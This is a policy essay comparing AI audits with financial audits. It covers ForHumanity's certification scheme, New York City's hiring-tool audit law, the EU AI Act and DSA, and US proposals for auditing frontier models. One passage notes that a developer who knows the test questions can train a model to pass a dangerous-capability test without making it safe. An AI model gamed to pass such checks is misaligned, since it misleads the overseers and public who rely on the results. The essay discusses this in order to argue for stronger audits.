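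*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a useful rule. If an auditor catches a company in a material misstatement, the auditor should report it even after the company corrects it, because a company that lied once no longer deserves to be trusted on the rest. The paper would apply the same rule to dangerous faults in AI. An audit that lets the developer quietly fix each problem and then pass would hide from the public how unsafe the system was when the audit began.

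### How AI systems differ from accounts

Carrier acknowledges several differences besides the faster pace of change. Only numbers flow through a financial audit, he writes, while an AI system processes data about who people are, and its makers' biases and ethical choices are built into it. The auditor therefore needs to understand ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. Industry specialists wrote the accounting rules, whereas ForHumanity invites anyone to help draft its criteria, which Carrier thinks gives society more control. He also hopes for a single global rulebook, unlike accounting, which has separate American and international ones.

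A larger difference than any of these is that financial accounts measure a company's affairs in a single unit, money. An auditor can add items up, compare an error with the year's profit and decide whether it is big enough to matter. No such unit exists for AI. An updated hiring tool may make fewer mistakes overall but more about disabled applicants, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of error counts before an auditor can judge whether the tool has improved.

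Langenbucher adds that financial auditors work with terms whose meanings the profession has settled, such as "materiality" (whether an error is large enough to affect decisions) and "going concern" (whether the company can stay in business). Even AI researchers are far from agreeing on what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. An audit team that mixes lawyers, who are used to vague terms, with programmers, who are used to exact ones, has to build a common understanding before it can begin. Much of its work also involves predicting how a system will behave or how a court will interpret a new law. She expects more errors as a result, so she rejects strict liability, under which an auditor would have to pay for a wrong verdict even after careful work.

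She also doubts that reputation will keep AI auditors honest. A large accounting firm could lose many clients if it is caught helping one of them cheat. A new AI audit firm has little reputation to lose and may benefit from granting certificates too easily. Established firms have more to lose but also sell consulting to the same companies, the conflict of interest that Andersen had. The historical evidence is more encouraging. Bourveau and colleagues found that even before 1934, companies tended to choose auditors with many clients and knowledge of their industry, qualities that suggest independence and competence. But those companies were trying to convince investors who could take their money elsewhere.

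BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* defends the comparison. BABL AI sells AI audits, and its head, Shea Brown, is Carrier's co-author, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that the comparison rests on the structure of a financial audit, not on balance sheets. An audit connects a claim, some evidence and an independent opinion, and the same structure can serve for AI. This argument is sound as a reply to people who dismiss the comparison merely because software is complicated. However, the opinion is only as good as the "agreed-upon criteria" behind it, and AI lacks such criteria. In *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework*, IPIE (2025), an international panel of researchers, found that current AI audits rarely use independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence.

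### A standing board instead of a fixed rulebook

Manheim and colleagues accept the comparison with accounting but take a different lesson from it. They argue that AI should copy the standing body that keeps audit standards up to date, as FASB does by issuing guidance whenever a new accounting problem appears. Standards for AI go out of date much faster. Within about a year of its launch, ChatGPT had moved to a new underlying model and could read and create images. An audit standard written for the first version would not have covered most of what the later one could do. In early 2023, programmers also linked copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no earlier audit of the model had tested for.

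AI audits have a problem that financial audits do not, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass without making it safe. Carrier wants the rules public so that companies can build to meet them. This works for a duty such as keeping records, but it works badly for a test of dangerous abilities. The board would have to publish the principle behind such a test and keep some of the tests secret.

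Manheim and colleagues also prefer broad principles, with adaptable rules beneath them, to fixed numerical limits, because companies drift towards whatever limit they are given. The Enron case supports this view, since by Carrier's own account Enron and Andersen used the clarity of the rules to find loopholes. But principles leave more to the auditor's judgement, and a captured auditor can abuse that judgement as easily as a loophole.

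They disagree with Carrier most sharply about what an audit is for. A financial auditor can find that a company's debts exceed its assets and still sign the accounts, because the accounts are true. By analogy, an AI auditor should establish what a system can do and what its developer did to make it safe, and let regulators and the public decide whether that is acceptable. Carrier's pass-or-fail certificate combines the two jobs. It shows the public that the company met the rules, but leaves out much of the detail that makes audited accounts useful to prospective investors.

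Carrier has answers to some of this. The plan he described to Brunner allowed for the rules to change. Paid staff would collect proposals from the public and, every quarter, submit new rules and the objections to them to an independent board. On Pondering AI he said that an audit should cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Manheim and colleagues similarly call for auditors to examine the process as well as the product. Carrier would also require companies to disclose the risks that remain, so the public could see more than a certificate.

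On this view ForHumanity could itself become the standing board, but it lacks the backing that FASB had from its first year. The SEC already had legal power over company accounts, and it backed the new board by presuming that accounts which broke the board's rules were misleading. It also pointed to the resources that the private sector had committed. ForHumanity relies mostly on volunteers, and a developer that ignores its criteria faces no such presumption. Manheim and colleagues do not solve this either, because they leave their board's funding, structure and powers to a coalition of companies, auditors and governments, although they warn that the industry may try to capture it.

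## From a voluntary seal to audits required by law

Carrier first wrote about independent audits of AI in 2017. In those early posts, he proposed that ForHumanity itself audit the developers. By February 2019, he wanted outside audit firms to do this instead. In MOSTLY AI's early 2023 podcast *How to effectively audit AI with Ryan Carrier*, when the host brought up who would do the auditing, he replied, "It would never be For Humanity." He has changed his mind most clearly about who should do the audits, and much less about whether the law should require them.

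### A seal that buyers would reward

The 2019 plan relied on customers. A company that passed its audit could license the SAFEAI logo for its packaging, and failed audits would be public. Carrier wanted to make responsible AI profitable and dangerous AI costly, and he asked readers to buy products that carried the seal.

In that post, Carrier pointed out that the SEC had eventually made companies follow common accounting rules, and he promised equally robust oversight of AI, but he did not call for a law. He was more explicit in his interview with Brunner, from about 2020, where he described how accounting rules became law and added, "We seek a similar success". He therefore seems to have always intended the seal as a first step toward a law.

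### The 2021 paper

In 2021 Carrier called for mandatory audits outright. The same year he was one of 20 authors of a more cautious proposal. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, were mainly concerned with automated systems that can kill or injure people, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. They proposed an audit with three parts:

- **Assessment.** Before a system goes into use, its developer lists the risks and how it has reduced them.
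- **Audit trail.** The system records what it does, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or a near miss.
- **Adherence.** The system follows the rules of the place and industry in which it operates. National boards, one for each industry, would settle doubtful cases.

The audit trail is the most useful addition to Carrier's own scheme because a recorder keeps producing evidence after the audit, while a certificate describes the system only on the day it was audited. The paper also calls for companies to publish anonymised accident data, which goes further than aviation, where releasing individual incident reports is voluntary.

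Insurers, courts and governments could make companies accept such audits. Insurers could refuse to cover a fleet of self-driving cars that had not been audited. In lawsuits, courts could treat an audit as part of the care they expect from a company. Government agencies could require audits under laws they already enforce, or legislators could offer tax breaks. Because these systems were still new, Falco and colleagues preferred incentives to compulsion while regulators learned about the risks.

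They also conceded that AI auditors were "currently not legally liable" for misrepresenting a system's safety, although their reputations could suffer. This concession is important because Carrier, whose name is on the paper, bases his argument partly on auditors' liability. In 2021, legislators or contracts still had to create that liability.

### From 2023 to 2026

On the MOSTLY AI podcast, Carrier argued for compulsory audits that vary with risk. A joke generator would need very little auditing, while facial recognition at a border would need a great deal. He would exempt only the lowest-risk systems and leave governments to ban the worst. ForHumanity also advocated compulsory audits in its manual from the same period, but the scheme described there is voluntary.

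AI Data Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, apparently from 2024, gives a slightly narrower version, in which he wanted mandatory audits for all high-risk AI and voluntary adoption of ForHumanity's rules in the market. In 2025 he told Pondering AI that ForHumanity pursues both by submitting its rules to governments willing to approve them and, elsewhere, looking for companies that will adopt them by choice. Although he supported a mandate, he had limited faith in law because, in his view, people break laws much as drivers ignore speed limits. He still trusted consumer demand more, and hoped ForHumanity would one day run public campaigns like those against smoking.

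ForHumanity's January 2026 draft on hiring software allows for both voluntary audits and audits required by law. Over nine years, Carrier has become more explicit about wanting a mandate, while still looking to buyers to demand audits. His position is coherent if voluntary audits help develop the rules and train auditors before a law arrives, but less so if buyers really are the stronger force, because he would then need to explain why their demand has produced so few audits.

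### Has the voluntary route worked?

In early 2023 Carrier said that few companies were ready for a proper audit and that almost all the work was preparation. He expected the first true AI audits within 12 to 24 months. When AI Data Analytics Network later asked him for tangible results, he mentioned a data protection scheme under review, groups that license ForHumanity's work, people enrolled in its courses and its growing membership. He did not name a company that had passed an audit, which would have been an obvious result to cite. An undated fundraising appeal for ForHumanity, evidently older, says only that audits were beginning "in a test environment".

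Carrier says buyers now question sellers about bias and data protection, but they can do this without asking for an audit, and sellers can answer the questions themselves. Companies do pay for certificates they expect customers to recognise. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. ForHumanity therefore has to persuade buyers to ask for its own, less familiar certificate as well.

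Carrier cites OpenAI as a company that endorses audits without undergoing one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that companies like his should submit to independent audits before they release new systems. Carrier told Pondering AI that OpenAI had come "not even close" to having an audit and could not pass one. OpenAI has let outside groups test its models, but under his strict definition he would call that an assessment, not an audit. His claim that OpenAI could not pass is a guess, since nobody had run the audit.

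### Waiting for the regulators

Approval by a regulator would give ForHumanity's rules an authority that a charity cannot supply. The organisation has sought it mainly for its rules on AI and personal data, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart. Carrier's fundraising appeal describes work towards approval by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In about 2024 he said that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, was reviewing the European scheme. He assumed it would be approved within six to 12 months, but in 2025 he was still waiting.

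There is no sign that either approval has come. The board normally publishes an opinion before a scheme can join its register. Its opinions on certification between December 2024 and April 2026, listed in EDPB's *Certification*, deal with other organisations' schemes, including those of the Luxembourg-based Europrivacy and the accounting firm BDO. The British register, ICO's *Certification schemes register*, has no entry under ForHumanity's name. The schemes the ICO has approved cover narrower matters, such as age checks and the disposal of old computers.

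Other organisations have won approval, so the process is slow but possible. ForHumanity may have made approval harder to get by writing criteria specifically for AI. Even if it succeeds, audits would not become mandatory, as Carrier wants, because certification under the GDPR is voluntary. A regulator would be confirming that the criteria are a good way to show compliance, and companies could still ignore them.

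### New York City requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a test of mandatory audits. It covers employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

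The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's ratio is 0.6. Carrier discussed a similar calculation on the MOSTLY AI podcast. Under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline on discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for the cause. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

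ForHumanity's manual lists the New York audit among the public requirements that its criteria are meant to follow. But the city does not require auditors to use those criteria or hold ForHumanity's qualification, and it has no accreditation system of its own. It adopted two of Carrier's elements, the independent auditor and the yearly cycle, but not the pass-or-fail verdict or the supervision of auditors.

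In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students visit the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and look for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. Local Law 144 applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the researchers named their study after this problem.

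The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. Misdirected calls may be one reason, since operators at the city's helpline sent 75% of test calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

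These results fit poorly with Carrier's claim that people do the work when they expect an outsider to check it, but they don't refute it. Employers in New York had little reason to expect a check, because the city relied on complaints from applicants who often could not know that a tool had rejected them. A mandate needs an official to find the companies that never hire an auditor. Carrier's design also gives that job to the state, but he says much less about it than about the auditor's duties.

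### Where Europe accepts a company's own word

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets many of the duties that ForHumanity wants audits to cover. For high-risk systems, these include managing risk, checking data and keeping records. But the act often lets developers judge their own compliance.

| Type of AI | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices | A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised |
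| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the developer fully applies recognised European standards and chooses to check itself |
| Most other high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The developer |

Carrier objected to self-assessment on the MOSTLY AI podcast, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act and ForHumanity was advising the European standards bodies on how the checks should work. The final act follows his advice by ruling out self-assessment for some dangerous products, but it still lets the maker of a hiring tool assess its own product and sign its own declaration. When Carrier spoke, ForHumanity was writing criteria for 58 uses of such tools.

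Companies also have longer to prepare. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also postpones the deadline that Carrier expected to bring companies to his auditors. In 2023 he thought enforcement would begin in 2025.

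Another European law comes closer to what he wants. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, a rule similar to ForHumanity's. Their verdict can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", which lets them express doubts that a strict pass or fail would hide. The EU has thus accepted the case for compulsory yearly audits of a few very large companies, but it lets most makers of high-risk AI check themselves.

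### American plans for the most advanced models

In the United States, the argument over audits has shifted from hiring tools to the developers of the most powerful models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded the non-profit AVERI to promote such audits. The podcast discussion *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) cited weaknesses in new California and New York laws as part of the case for outside auditors. Irwin reports that the first draft of New York's law, the RAISE Act, required developers to hire an auditor, but that this requirement was removed before the governor signed the law.

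By November 2026 one state had passed an audit requirement and others were considering stronger ones:

| Measure | What the outsider examines | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether a developer keeps its own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Mass Wins Act, Massachusetts | The same question every year, plus the risk of catastrophe from models about every four months | Before a conference of the state legislature |
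| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough | Introduced, but unlikely to pass this Congress |

Illinois comes closest to repeating a weakness in Carrier's scheme, which lets companies set some of their own standards. If a developer promises little, the auditor has little to check, just as a hiring company can set itself a loose limit on drift. The federal bill addresses this by requiring an assessment of whether the promises are adequate, but that requires expert judgement and would be hard to turn into pass-or-fail rules.

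Massachusetts would have auditors check compliance once a year, much as Carrier wants, and have separate evaluators estimate how dangerous the models are. The evaluators could see models before release, which answers the objection that an audit at deployment comes too late to change much. However, the outside bodies could make recommendations to the companies, which Carrier does not allow auditors to do.

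The Massachusetts plan also needs many skilled people. Five developers with only one model each would still need about 20 examinations a year, counting one compliance audit and three risk evaluations for each. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would let the government do some of the checking while the number of private auditors grows. Carrier has no comparable plan for the interim. ForHumanity's courses may help supply people for the compliance audits, but not for the risk evaluations.

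The developers now favour outside checks too, at least in principle. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a system of third-party audits, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that both companies were developing private oversight systems while asking for external ones. This does not settle who chooses the checkers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This would go further than Carrier, who lets the client choose and pay the auditor.

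By contrast, Anthropic's draft of a federal law would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026, after Politico had published the confidential text. A licence here means permission from the state, so the nearest equivalent in Carrier's design is accreditation. Dropping such a requirement would ease the shortage of evaluators, but it would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, so an unfavourable evaluation would not by itself keep the model off the market. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.
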